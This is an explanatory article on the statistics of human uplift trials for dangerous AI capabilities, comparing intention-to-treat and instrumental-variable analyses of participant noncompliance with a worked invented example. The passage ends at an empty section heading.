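# Handling participant noncompliance in human uplift studies of dangerous AI capabilities

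## What uplift trials measure and how participants depart from the plan

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers usually recruit volunteers and randomly assign half to an AI arm, which gets an AI system (these days one or more chatbots) and the ordinary internet, and half to a control arm, which gets the internet alone. Both arms attempt the same task. In studies of misuse, the task stands in for a step toward serious harm, such as growing cells and assembling DNA in a laboratory, troubleshooting a virology experiment on paper, or breaking into a simulated computer network. If the AI arm succeeds more often, the difference in success rates is the uplift.

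Some participants who are given the AI hardly use it, and some who are assigned to work without it use it anyway. Any such gap between a participant's assigned condition and what they did is noncompliance. Researchers can compare everyone as assigned, estimate the effect among people whose use of the AI followed their assignment, or restrict the comparison to people who kept to the rules. These methods can give results different enough to change the conclusion about a model.

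### Why developers and governments run these trials

Most tests of an AI system involve no user. The tester gives the model a fixed set of questions and scores its answers, which measures the model's knowledge. Uplift studies test whether a person with little training could get that knowledge out of the model and act on it. Demand for these studies has grown with the demand for safety testing generally. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of the most capable models, and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. Leading developers have also committed to risk thresholds that depend on evaluation results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own uplift trials on acquiring bioweapons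 contributed to its decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety level.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the word "uplift". RAND, a research organisation, uses it for any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Security Institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, has meant a change in performance from one model version to the next. Paskov and colleagues concede that the name is a misnomer, since some uplift studies find that AI access does not help.

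An uplift trial depends on random assignment to make its arms comparable. If a developer instead compared people who had chosen to use a chatbot with people who had not, the users might be keener, better at biology or more patient, and any of these could raise their success rate with no help from the chatbot. Under random assignment, chance alone decides who lands in which arm, so skill, patience and everything else differ between the arms only by luck. Those differences can still matter at the usual sample sizes (the median was 110 people among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners). This balance is guaranteed only for the arms as originally assigned and can't be assumed for groups that form afterwards through participants' own choices, such as "the people who used the AI".

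### Five departures from the plan

In the simplest departure from the plan, a participant in the AI arm never opens the AI. They may distrust it, prefer videos, or have given up on the task.

Take-up, the share of a group that used the AI, has no fixed meaning until researchers state how much use counts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recorded totals in the AI arm that ranged from near zero to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) over an eight-week laboratory trial. A participant near the bottom of that range would count as a user under the rule "at least one query", but almost certainly not under the example rule in *Principles and Guidelines*, which requires using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. A strict rule labels as non-users some people who did get a little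 help from the AI, so their successes look like successes without it.

Unskilled use is harder to classify, because the participant has broken no rule. They may open the chatbot every day but ask vague questions, miss errors in the replies and gain little. Zhang and colleagues found that language models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, so the novices missed much of the available help. In one task studied by Hong and colleagues, participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences and reagents from the models. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice to generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Unskilled use is not noncompliance in the statistical sense, so a method that corrects for people who ignored the AI will not correct for people who used it badly. Whether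 a study should correct for poor skill at all depends on whom it is meant to represent.

Control participants can depart from the plan in the opposite way, by using AI when researchers assigned them to work without it. This is called contamination. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that drug trials have less of this problem, because patients can seldom get an experimental drug outside the trial, whereas chatbots are easy to open in a browser. Some contamination may be accidental, since search engines now show AI summaries above their results. Zhang and colleagues had control participants search through a tab that omits the summaries, and they logged all AI use on their own platform, but they could not rule out use elsewhere. They were somewhat reassured that most participants on the written tasks were in-person staff paid by the hour, who had little reason to cheat because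 good answers earned no bonus. When Hong and colleagues asked at the end of their trial, 4 of 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use.

It is uncertain how far such admissions can be trusted. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, about whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study there. About four in five answered through lists, reporting only how many of the listed statements were true of them, so that nobody had to admit to the sensitive one. The item's designers acknowledge that it does not separate forbidden use from use that the study allowed. The title's finding is reassuring for online trials in general, but less so for an uplift trial, where the task is hard and the missing tool is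 the one being tested.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination from spillover, in which a control participant never uses an AI but gets its advice from someone in the other arm. A log of AI use would not show this.

Dropping out differs from the other four departures because it can leave data missing. If a participant stops opening the chatbot in week three but stays to the end, the researchers still know whether that person succeeded, but they have to decide which effect they want to estimate. If a participant moves to another city in week three, the researchers may have no result for that person. In *The estimands framework*, a primer for medical researchers, Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024) insist on separating these two problems even though they often occur together, as when someone loses interest in the treatment and then in the trial.

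How much data is missing when participants leave depends on the outcome being measured. If success means finishing a laboratory task, anyone who leaves before finishing counts as not having finished, so little data is missing. In their main analysis, Hong and colleagues counted the 25 of 153 participants who left early or attended too few sessions as non-completers. If success means the score on a final test, researchers have to assume something about how the people who left would have scored. Assuming they would have scored like those who stayed is convenient but often wrong, because people who are failing have more reason to leave. The control arm may also lose more of these people than the AI arm, because struggling without a chatbot is tedious. The participants who remain in each arm are then no longer the groups that randomization created. No method for handling noncompliance fixes this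 problem. Researchers need to follow up with the people who left, or make an explicit assumption about their results and check how much the conclusion depends on it.

### Assignment, use and outcome

Below, Z denotes assignment and is 1 for a person in the AI arm and 0 for a person in the control arm. D denotes use and is 1 if the person used the AI, as the study defines use, and 0 if not. Y denotes the outcome and is 1 if the person succeeded at the task and 0 if they failed. Noncompliance means that Z and D differ for some participants.

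Each person also has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result they would get if they used the AI, and Y(0) the result they would get if they did not. The effect of the AI on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). The trouble, which the economists Imbens and Angrist (1994) take as their starting point, is that nobody ever observes both numbers for the same individual. What the researchers see is

Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0),

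which is just Y(1) for users and Y(0) for everyone else. The other half of each person's story is missing, and the study has to fill it in, on average, from other people. Random assignment makes that reasonable, because the people in one arm are a fair stand-in for the people in the other.

The notation lets the outcome depend on D but not on Z, which assumes that assignment to an arm affects the outcome only through use of the AI. This assumption is called the exclusion restriction. It would fail if a control participant learned that others had a chatbot and tried less hard out of disappointment.

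Use of the AI also has potential values. D(1) is whether a person would use the AI if assigned it, and D(0) is whether they would use it if assigned to go without. These values define four types of people. A complier uses the AI only if assigned it, so D(1) = 1 and D(0) = 0. A never-taker would not use it under either assignment, while an always-taker would use it under both. A defier would use it only if assigned to go without, but analysts normally assume there are no defiers, and they seem unlikely to be common in this setting. Because assignment does not affect a person's type, randomization balances the types across the arms on average, as it does skill and patience.

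What the researchers can see is narrower than the type:

| | Used the AI (D = 1) | Did not use it (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| AI arm (Z = 1) | complier or always-taker | never-taker |
| Control arm (Z = 0) | always-taker | complier or never-taker |

A participant in the AI arm who doesn't use the AI must be a never-taker. In the control arm, the records don't distinguish never-takers from compliers, because neither group uses AI. Always-takers are identifiable in the control arm, where they use AI despite their assignment, but not in the AI arm, where compliers use it too.

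Researchers can still estimate the share of each type without knowing every participant's type. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide for people who run field experiments, gives an example in which 10% of the treatment group did not take the treatment and are therefore never-takers, while 10% of the control group took it and are always-takers. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, each share should be about the same in the other group, which leaves about 80% of the whole sample as compliers.

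### An invented trial

A small made-up trial, whose true values are known, shows how these concepts fit together. Two hundred novices attempt a laboratory task, 100 in each arm. No one in the control arm uses AI, so there are no always-takers, and no one in either arm drops out.

| Group | People | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm, used the AI | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| AI arm, did not use it | 40 | 4 | 10% |
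| AI arm, everyone | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| Control arm, everyone (no AI use) | 100 | 13 | 13% |

The researchers would have only those data and would not see the underlying success rates. Compliers succeed 15% of the time without AI and 30% of the time with it, while never-takers succeed 10% of the time in either arm. The 60 users in the AI arm are compliers and the 40 non-users are never-takers, and the control arm contains the same mixture. The control arm's 13 successes therefore include 9 from compliers (15% of 60) and 4 from never-takers (10% of 40), though the researchers see only the total. The counts match the underlying rates exactly to keep the arithmetic simple; in a real trial of this size, they would vary by several people either way.

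For compliers, using the AI doubles the chance of success, from 15% to 30%. Never-takers do worse than compliers even when neither has any AI, 10% against 15%, plausibly because people who don't bother to open a chatbot may not try very hard at the task either. This difference makes the trial awkward to analyse. Having an AI and ignoring it did no harm here, but the non-users in the AI arm still did worse than the control arm, 10% against 13%, because all 40 of them are never-takers, while the control arm includes both compliers and never-takers.

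Dropout could also change these figures. If ten of the 87 control participants who failed had gone home before the final assessment and the researchers had left them out of the analysis, the control arm's success rate would have risen to 13 out of 90, or 14.4%. The gap between the arms would have narrowed from 9 percentage points to 7.6, even though nobody's use of AI had changed.

### Choosing the effect before the analysis

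"The effect of the AI" in this trial could mean the effect of offering it to everyone, the effect of using it among those who would do so, or perhaps the effect it would have if everyone could be persuaded to use it. Drug trials have the same ambiguity when patients stop taking their tablets, and medical regulators now have a vocabulary for it. The main text is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline known as E9(R1) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common technical requirements for medicines. Its central term is the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including how departures from the assigned condition are treated. Kahan and colleagues list regulators in Europe, the United States, Canada and several other places that now require an estimand in applications for new medicines.

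An estimand has five parts. In the invented trial, the population is novices, the conditions are internet plus AI and internet alone, the endpoint is success at the task, and the summary measure is the difference between the two success rates. The fifth part is the treatment of intercurrent events, which are events during the trial that change how the outcome should be interpreted. ICH counts events from the start of treatment. Kahan and colleagues count any event after randomisation, which suits uplift trials better because it includes participants who never start treatment. ICH also warns against regarding these events as mere defects to be designed away, because they happen in ordinary practice too. The same applies to uplift trials, since a would-be attacker with access to a chatbot may also ignore it.

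The guideline sets out five strategies for intercurrent events, and three of them correspond to the three ways of analysing an uplift trial:

- The treatment-policy strategy takes outcomes as they fall, whether or not people used the AI, and leads to an intention-to-treat analysis.
- The principal-stratum strategy asks about the effect within one type of person, here the compliers, and leads to an instrumental-variable estimate.
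- The hypothetical strategy asks what would have happened had everyone kept to their assigned condition, which is usually what people want from a per-protocol analysis.

The last match is the loosest. ICH cautions that an analysis of the people who followed the protocol may not correspond to any relevant estimand, because those people may differ between the two arms. The hypothetical question is also incomplete. Kahan and colleagues ask researchers to specify how the departure would have been avoided, since different mechanisms give different results. In an uplift trial, the never-takers might have used the AI if someone had ordered them to, paid them, or spent a week teaching them. Those are three different experiments, and the invented trial has no data on any of them because none of its never-takers use the tool.

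The two remaining strategies are a poor fit. The while-on-treatment strategy uses only results from before the departure, and a person who never opened the AI has no such period. The composite strategy counts the departure itself as a bad outcome. Kahan and colleagues advise against this when the event can occur in only one arm, as ignoring the AI does, because it creates an artificial difference between the arms.

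The field's own advice is still inconsistent on this point. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends making intention-to-treat the primary analysis and reporting the complier average causal effect (the average effect of using the AI among compliers) as a "sensitivity check". That label is wrong in ICH's terms. A sensitivity analysis keeps the estimand fixed and varies the assumptions, whereas the effect among compliers is a different estimand, and in the invented trial it should differ from the intention-to-treat effect even if every assumption holds. An appendix to the same framework correctly treats the two as distinct estimands to be reported separately.

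ICH allows a study to use a different strategy for each kind of event, and uplift trials have good reason to do so. A developer deciding whether to release a model might want the estimate to include the effect of non-use in the AI arm, because real users will also neglect the tool. The same developer might want to exclude the effect of contamination in the control arm, because the comparison of interest is with people who had no AI. This would mean using a treatment-policy strategy for non-use and a hypothetical strategy for contamination. The resulting estimand is sensible, but the hypothetical strategy needs assumptions that the trial's own data cannot confirm.

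## The case for counting everyone as assigned: intention-to-treat

An intention-to-treat (ITT) analysis compares everyone assigned to the AI arm with everyone assigned to the control arm, whatever they did afterward. In the invented trial, 22 of the 100 people in the AI arm succeeded, compared with 13 of the 100 in the control arm, so the ITT effect is 9 percentage points. This calculation includes the 40 people who ignored the chatbot, 4 of whom succeeded.

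A different 200 novices would have given a somewhat different answer. The standard error, which measures that chance variation, is

√(0.22 × 0.78 / 100 + 0.13 × 0.87 / 100) ≈ 0.053,

or 5.3 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 9 gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to 19.5 points. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Yet using the AI doubled the success rate among compliers, from 15% to 30%. Someone who read only "no significant difference" could easily conclude that the model was harmless.

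### Why trialists start with this estimate

The main argument for ITT is that it keeps the groups that randomization created. Detry and Lewis (2014) point out in *The Intention-to-Treat Principle*, a short guide for doctors, that whether patients stick to a treatment often depends on things that nobody anticipated or could measure and that also affect how well the patients do. In the invented trial, the never-takers were less likely to succeed with or without AI. If the researchers dropped the 40 non-users from the AI arm, they would be comparing compliers with a mixture of compliers and never-takers in the other arm, and some of the difference would not be caused by the chatbot.

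Researchers can also calculate the ITT estimate from each person's assignment and outcome alone, without recording who used the AI. This is an advantage when participants can open a chatbot at home. It means the estimate is 9 points however "use" is defined, whether as one query or daily reliance.

Analysts therefore have less room to choose a convenient answer. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, reviewed 100 drug and treatment trials from five leading medical journals. Seventy of these trials had a protocol available to check and analysed only the participants who followed it, but 26 of the 70 had not defined that group in advance. Detry and Lewis also mention a finding that trials using a "modified" ITT analysis, which leaves out or reassigns some participants, are more likely to report positive results. A developer testing its own model has a stake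 in the outcome, so a method that leaves it few decisions is useful.

However, analyses labelled intention-to-treat (ITT) do not always count everyone as assigned. *Intention-to-treat analysis may be more conservative than per protocol analysis* (Bai, Komorowski and colleagues, 2021) examined 164 comparisons from antibiotic trials and found that only 54 defined the ITT group by assignment alone. Another 95 included only patients who had taken at least one dose. The equivalent in an uplift trial would be to exclude anyone in the AI arm who never sent a query, which removes never-takers from that arm but keeps them in the other.

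Finally, decision-makers often want to know the effect of assignment. A developer releasing a model decides who gets access to it but has much less control over who uses it well. The relevant measure for that decision is how much success changes when people like the participants get access, including those who will ignore it. Detry and Lewis make the same point about medicines, whose real-world benefit depends partly on whether patients manage to take them.

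### How non-use and contamination shrink the estimate

The gap between 9 points and the 15-point effect among compliers comes from simple arithmetic. Under the exclusion restriction, never-takers succeed at the same rate in both arms, and so do always-takers, so neither group adds anything to the difference. Only compliers behave differently according to their assignment. If there are no defiers, the share of compliers equals the difference in take-up between the arms, and

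ITT effect = (take-up in AI arm − take-up in control arm) × effect among compliers.

In the invented trial, this is (60% − 0%) × 15 points = 9 points. The instrumental-variable estimate is based on the reverse calculation, which divides the 9 points by the difference in take-up to recover the 15 points.

Contamination also reduces the difference in take-up, by raising AI use in the control arm. Suppose that 20 of the 60 compliers in each arm were instead always-takers, people who would find a chatbot even when told not to. The AI arm's result would not change. In the control arm, those 20 people would succeed 30% of the time instead of 15%, which adds three successes and raises the arm's total from 13 to 16. The table compares this trial with the original and with one in which all 200 people are compliers. In every row, using the AI raises a complier's chance of success by 15 percentage points.

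| 100 people in each arm | Take-up, AI arm | Take-up, control arm | Success, AI arm | Success, control arm | ITT effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their assignment | 100% | 0% | 30% | 15% | 15 points (3.6 to 26.4) |
| The invented trial | 60% | 0% | 22% | 13% | 9 points (−1.5 to 19.5) |
| The invented trial with contamination | 60% | 20% | 22% | 16% | 6 points (−4.8 to 16.8) |

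Only the first row is statistically significant. Dilution shrinks the effect, and halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of participants needed to detect it. The second row requires about 2.3 times as many participants as the first for the same chance of detection, and the third requires about 5.7 times as many.

Spillover also narrows the gap in outcomes between the arms, but it doesn't change the measured difference in take-up, because control participants who get the AI's advice second-hand never use the AI themselves. The formula above would therefore understate the dilution.

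### When "no difference" is the reassuring answer

In an ordinary drug trial, this shrinkage is tolerable and even welcome. The company has to prove that its drug works, and patients who skip their tablets make that harder, so the evidence is stronger if the drug passes anyway. Dilution errs on the side of caution because approving a useless drug is a worse mistake than rejecting a useful one.

In a misuse trial, the more serious mistake is to conclude that a dangerous model gives no uplift. Non-use in the treatment arm and contamination in the control arm both bias the result towards that conclusion, so a badly run trial is more likely than a well-run one to find no uplift.

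Medical statisticians know this problem from non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than the existing one by more than a stated margin. A company might run one for a drug that is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Detry and Lewis give the example of an ineffective new treatment tested against an effective standard one. If many patients assigned the standard treatment don't take it, they fare badly too, and the ineffective treatment looks as good. Similarly, the two arms of an uplift trial look alike when the chatbot would help but most of the AI arm hardly uses it.

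Mo and colleagues describe simulations of this risk in which the new treatment is worse by the full margin of 10 percentage points. With perfect adherence, the trial wrongly declares it non-inferior 2.5% of the time. If 10% of participants switch to the other arm's treatment, the error rate rises to as much as 8–10%. Under the dilution formula, 10% switching in each direction reduces the difference in take-up to 90% − 10% = 80%, so a 10-point deficit looks like 8 points and the trial is more likely to declare the treatment non-inferior.

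These errors can build up over successive trials. Mo and colleagues use the term "biocreep" for a series of trials in which each slightly worse treatment becomes the standard for the next. In their simulation, when 30% of each arm switched, a series of four trials had a 7% chance of ending with a treatment 40% less effective than the original. Uplift testing could drift similarly if each new model's comparison group used the previous model. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called the general worry a "boiling frog" problem, because gradual changes in the reference point can hide a large change in absolute capability.

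ITT usually dilutes the difference between arms, but it can also exaggerate it. Mo and colleagues found that ITT exaggerated the new treatment's inferiority when patients who abandoned it took something worse than either treatment. An uplift trial would have a comparable problem if control participants, annoyed at having no chatbot, stopped using the internet too. The control arm would then do worse than people with ordinary internet access, and the trial would overstate the chatbot's uplift.

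### Does the problem show up in real trials?

Official guidance has never agreed on how to analyze non-inferiority trials. CONSORT, the group behind the standard checklist for reporting trials, published an extension for these trials, *Reporting of noninferiority and equivalence randomized trials* (2006), because they are particularly difficult to analyze and interpret. According to Mo and colleagues, its 2012 update advised adding an analysis other than ITT. European regulators gave ITT and per-protocol analyses equal weight in 2000, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2016 against relying on ITT but did not recommend an alternative. However, the FDA's guidance for antibiotics makes ITT the primary analysis, as Bai and colleagues note.

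Bai and colleagues also found that ITT was often the more cautious choice. Its confidence interval extended further than the per-protocol interval in the direction unfavourable to the new antibiotic in 56% of the 164 comparisons. Only the per-protocol analysis showed non-inferiority in 12 comparisons, and only ITT did in 7. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority Trials*, found that the choice of analysis changed the conclusion in 5 of 117 comparisons, and that ITT was the stricter analysis in 4 of them.

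Bai's result is good evidence against a rule that ITT always favours "no difference", but the reason for it probably does not carry over to uplift trials. The ITT and per-protocol analyses gave similar estimates on average, and ITT was more cautious because its intervals were wider. Treatment succeeded in 89% of patients who followed the protocol and 44% of those excluded from the per-protocol analysis. Including the excluded patients moved the overall success rate closer to 50%, where a yes-or-no outcome is most variable. Bai and colleagues point out that the effect would reverse if success were already at or below 50% and the excluded people did even worse. Many hard laboratory tasks fit that description, and so does the invented trial. Adherence in the antibiotic trials was also fairly good, with about 86% of patients in a typical arm counted as per-protocol, so there was less dilution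 than there would be at 60% take-up.

The danger of dilution does not make per-protocol analysis safe. *Superiority and non-inferiority* describes growing scepticism about per-protocol analysis, even in non-inferiority trials, because it undoes the randomization and researchers define the per-protocol group in many different ways.

### Ruling out an uplift

Part of the false reassurance comes from treating a non-significant result as proof of no uplift, which would be a mistake even if everyone used the AI as assigned. The usual significance test assumes no difference between the arms, and a non-significant result means only that the data were too weak to reject that assumption. In the invented trial, the data are compatible with both no uplift and an uplift of 19 points. If the true difference were 9 points, a trial of this size would reach significance only about 40% of the time.

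To rule out a worrying uplift, researchers decide beforehand on the smallest uplift that would worry them, called the margin. They then assume that the true uplift is at least that large, and reject the assumption if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval falls below the margin. An equivalence test also requires the lower end of the interval to be above minus the margin. For misuse, the upper end is the important one, because the concern is that a chatbot could make novices better at dangerous tasks such as growing viruses.

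The upper limit in the invented trial is 19.5 points, so the researchers could rule out an access effect of 20 points but not one of 15. If the AI had no effect and both arms succeeded 13% of the time, a trial would need about 180 people in each arm for an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 10 points, and about 710 in each arm for the same chance of ruling out 5 points. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 people in total.

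Hong and colleagues designed their eight-week laboratory trial as a superiority trial, to detect a benefit from AI. Four of 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and 5 of 76 in the control arm (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, so the AI arm's rate was 0.79 times the control arm's. The 95% interval for that ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower control-arm rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

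They do use an upper limit to say how large an effect the trial rules out. After seeing the results, they fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. The model estimated that AI access had a 1.4-fold effect on a typical task, with an upper limit of 2.6-fold. The core sequence has the same upper limit, but that figure measures a different quantity and was calculated differently. The pooled upper limit is more useful than "no significant difference" because a reader can compare it with the size of uplift that would be dangerous.

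A reader also has to decide whether danger lies in the ratio or in the number of extra successes. On the absolute scale, the counts for the core sequence give an upper limit of roughly 7 percentage points, which is about as large as the starting rate of 6.6%. Mo and colleagues list this choice of scale among the decisions researchers must make when setting a margin. In medicine, Aberegg and colleagues found that 58% of trials reported no justification for their margin. Hong and colleagues say there is no consensus on how much novice uplift is meaningful. A developer that picks the margin after seeing the interval can declare almost any result reassuring.

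*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to state in the abstract whether a trial tests for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, and to consider equivalence testing when they expect little or no effect. Both recommendations would help, but its advice to require p < 0.005 for new causal claims is riskier in this setting. The paper justifies this threshold on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. In a superiority trial of misuse, however, a stricter threshold makes real uplift harder to detect. It would be cautious in a trial meant to show that uplift is below a margin, because it would raise the upper confidence limit on uplift and make that claim harder to prove.

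*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a protocol on volunteers, argues that statistical power and formal hypothesis testing make no sense for uplift studies. It recommends aiming for a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour, on the grounds that regulators and designers don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision. A small study can teach a lot about how people use a chatbot, but the claim about decisions is harder to accept, since Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its choice of safety level for Claude Opus 4. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, offers a more practical rule for small studies, which is to report clearly what the sample was and was not large enough to show.

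### The effect of access and the effect of use

Equivalence testing and larger samples do not remove dilution. Suppose researchers repeated the invented trial with 2,000 people in each arm and got the same success rates. The interval would narrow to between 6.7 and 11.3 points, and they could rule out an uplift of 12 points with confidence. That conclusion would be correct for the effect of having access to the model, but not for the effect of using it, which is 15 points among compliers.

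Defenders of ITT can reply that it gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of offering the chatbot, however many people ignore the offer. In the invented trial, that effect is an average of 9 more successes per 100 novices offered the chatbot. This number should not be read as the benefit of using the chatbot. *Intention-to-treat. What is the question?* makes the same distinction about diet studies, arguing that an ITT analysis shows what happens when researchers assign people to a diet but cannot show how well the diet works in people who stick to it.

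This reply is right about the statistics, and it answers the objection when the decision is about access for people like the participants. It is weaker if the people of concern would use the AI more than the participants did, because access would have a larger effect on them. In medicine, Detry and Lewis say, analysts usually assess side effects according to the treatment patients actually received rather than the one they were assigned, since it makes little sense to attribute a reaction to a drug the patient never took. They accept that this may overstate the harm likely in practice. In a misuse trial, success at the task is the harm, so this practice is a precedent for looking beyond the ITT estimate. However, comparing users with non-users directly would bring back the selection problem that randomization was meant to solve.

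Researchers would avoid much of the confusion by stating which effect they are reporting. For the invented trial, they could write that offering novices the AI alongside the internet raised success by an estimated 9 percentage points (95% interval −1.5 to 19.5), and that 60% of those offered the AI used it. Readers can tell from the take-up figure that the effect of using the AI may be considerably larger.

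## The case for estimating the effect among compliers: instrumental variables

Researchers can also use the take-up figures to estimate the effect of using the AI. An instrumental-variable (IV) estimate divides the ITT effect by the difference in take-up between the arms. For the invented trial, this gives 9 / 0.6 = 15 percentage points. If certain assumptions hold, the result estimates the complier average causal effect (CACE), which economists call the local average treatment effect (LATE).

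The instrument is the random assignment, which changes how many people use the AI. The analyst assumes that it affects their success in no other way. The method compares the same two randomized groups as ITT, rather than users with non-users, so the lower motivation of never-takers does not distort the estimate. But it requires assumptions that ITT does not, and the most important of them cannot be confirmed from the data.

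### Why dividing by take-up works

Imbens and Angrist (1994) proved the result in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993) examined the assumptions at greater length, including what happens when they fail.

The proof begins by writing each person's outcome as their result without the AI, plus the effect of the AI if they use it:

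Y = Y(0) + D × [Y(1) − Y(0)].

For someone in the AI arm, D equals D(1), and for someone in the control arm it equals D(0). Because assignment is random, both arms represent the same population. The expected difference between their success rates is therefore the population average of

[D(1) − D(0)] × [Y(1) − Y(0)].

The first bracket depends only on a person's type. It equals 1 for a complier, 0 for a never-taker or an always-taker, and −1 for a defier, who uses the AI only when told not to. So

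ITT effect = (share of compliers × effect among compliers) − (share of defiers × effect among defiers).

If there are no defiers, the second term disappears. The difference in take-up is the average of D(1) − D(0), which is then simply the share of compliers. Dividing one by the other gives

CACE = (success rate in AI arm − success rate in control arm) / (take-up in AI arm − take-up in control arm).

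Statisticians call this the Wald ratio. In the invented trial it is (22% − 13%) / (60% − 0%) = 15 percentage points, which matches the true effect among compliers.

The proof doesn't require the AI to help everyone equally. Imbens and Angrist point out that analysts had commonly assumed a constant effect because they needed it to get any answer. That would be a poor assumption for an uplift trial, where a chatbot might help one novice fix an experiment and mislead another. The Wald ratio averages these varying effects, but only among compliers.

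### What the assumptions mean in an uplift trial

The proof relies on random assignment, the exclusion restriction, the absence of defiers, a real difference in take-up, and no interference between participants.

Researchers have the most control over random assignment, but they can still spoil it, for example by letting a keen volunteer swap into the AI arm or by dropping people from the analysis after the trial has begun. If dropout biases the ITT estimate, the Wald ratio magnifies that bias.

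Imbens and Angrist warn that random assignment does not guarantee the exclusion restriction and that no test can establish it. Randomization makes the arms alike at the start, but people's morale or training may differ once they learn which arm they are in.

If nobody in the control arm uses AI, there can be no defiers, so the no-defiers assumption matters only when there is contamination. Imbens and Angrist consider it plausible for trials in which patients decide whether to comply. They think it may fail in a social programme where two officials screen applicants, because the official who admits more people overall may still reject some whom the other would have accepted, and those applicants are defiers.

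Defiers could hide a real effect completely. *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* (Angrist and Imbens, 1995) gives an example in which the treatment helps everyone but the arms show no difference. The same would happen in an uplift trial if, in every 100 people, the AI raised the success rate of 40 compliers by 10 percentage points and that of 20 defiers by 20 points. The AI would then add four successes per 100 people in each arm, and both the ITT effect and the Wald ratio would be zero.

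A real difference in take-up is the only requirement researchers can check directly, provided they recorded use accurately. If both arms used AI equally often, the ratio's denominator would be zero.

The last assumption, no interference, means one person's assignment does not affect another person's use or success. Spillover violates it. Suppose people in the AI arm of the invented trial passed on enough advice to raise the control arm from 13 successes to 16. The difference in take-up would still be 60 percentage points, so the estimate would fall to 6 / 0.6 = 10 points.

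### A larger estimate with a wider interval

The ITT interval in the invented trial ran from about −1.5 to 19.5 points. If the researchers treat take-up as a known 60%, they can divide both ends by 0.6 to get a CACE interval of roughly −2.4 to 32.4 points. Take-up is itself an estimate from 100 people. Imbens and Angrist's variance formula accounts for that uncertainty and gives nearly the same interval here, about −2.2 to 32.2 points.

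The CACE estimate is two thirds larger than the ITT estimate, and its standard error has grown in the same proportion, from 5.3 to 8.9 points. Both estimates are therefore about 1.7 standard errors from zero. If take-up is treated as known, the CACE estimate is statistically significant exactly when the ITT estimate is, so an analyst cannot use IV to make a null result significant. An ITT effect of zero divided by 0.6 is still zero, and a negative effect stays negative as long as the AI arm used the AI more than the control arm did.

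Dividing by take-up magnifies chance differences between the arms. If the AI had no effect but the AI arm happened to score 3 points higher, dividing by a take-up of 20% would give an estimated effect of 15 points, which would look alarming without its confidence interval.

The wider interval is useful when researchers want to rule out a dangerous uplift. The invented trial can exclude a 20-point effect of access, but it cannot exclude even a 30-point effect of use among compliers. The interval should be wider because 40 of 100 people ignored the chatbot, so the trial contains less information about its effect on those who use it.

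### When control participants use AI too

Now suppose that ten of the 60 compliers in each arm were always-takers instead. Each arm has 10 always-takers, 50 compliers and 40 never-takers.

| | Always-takers (10) | Compliers (50) | Never-takers (40) | Total successes | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 3 | 15 | 4 | 22 | 60% |
| Control arm | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 | 10% |

Dividing the ITT effect of 8 points by the 50-point difference in take-up gives a Wald ratio of 8 / 0.5 = 16 points. This is the true effect among these compliers, who succeed 30% of the time with the AI and 14% without it. The interval, again treating take-up as known, is about −5 to 37 points.

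Contamination has therefore changed whom the estimate describes without biasing it. In this version of the trial, the ten always-takers were better at the task to begin with. They would have succeeded 20% of the time without AI, so they gain only 10 points from it. Once they use AI in both arms, they drop out of the comparison, and the average effect among the remaining compliers rises from 15 points to 16.

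This affects how researchers should word their results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for reporting the effect "for participants who actually received and used AI". That wording is accurate in a trial without contamination, where those participants are the compliers. In this example, the 60 users in the AI arm include ten always-takers, and the average effect among all 60 is 15 points, while the Wald ratio gives 16. The gap is small here but would grow if there were more always-takers or if they differed more from the compliers.

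### When assignment changes more than AI use

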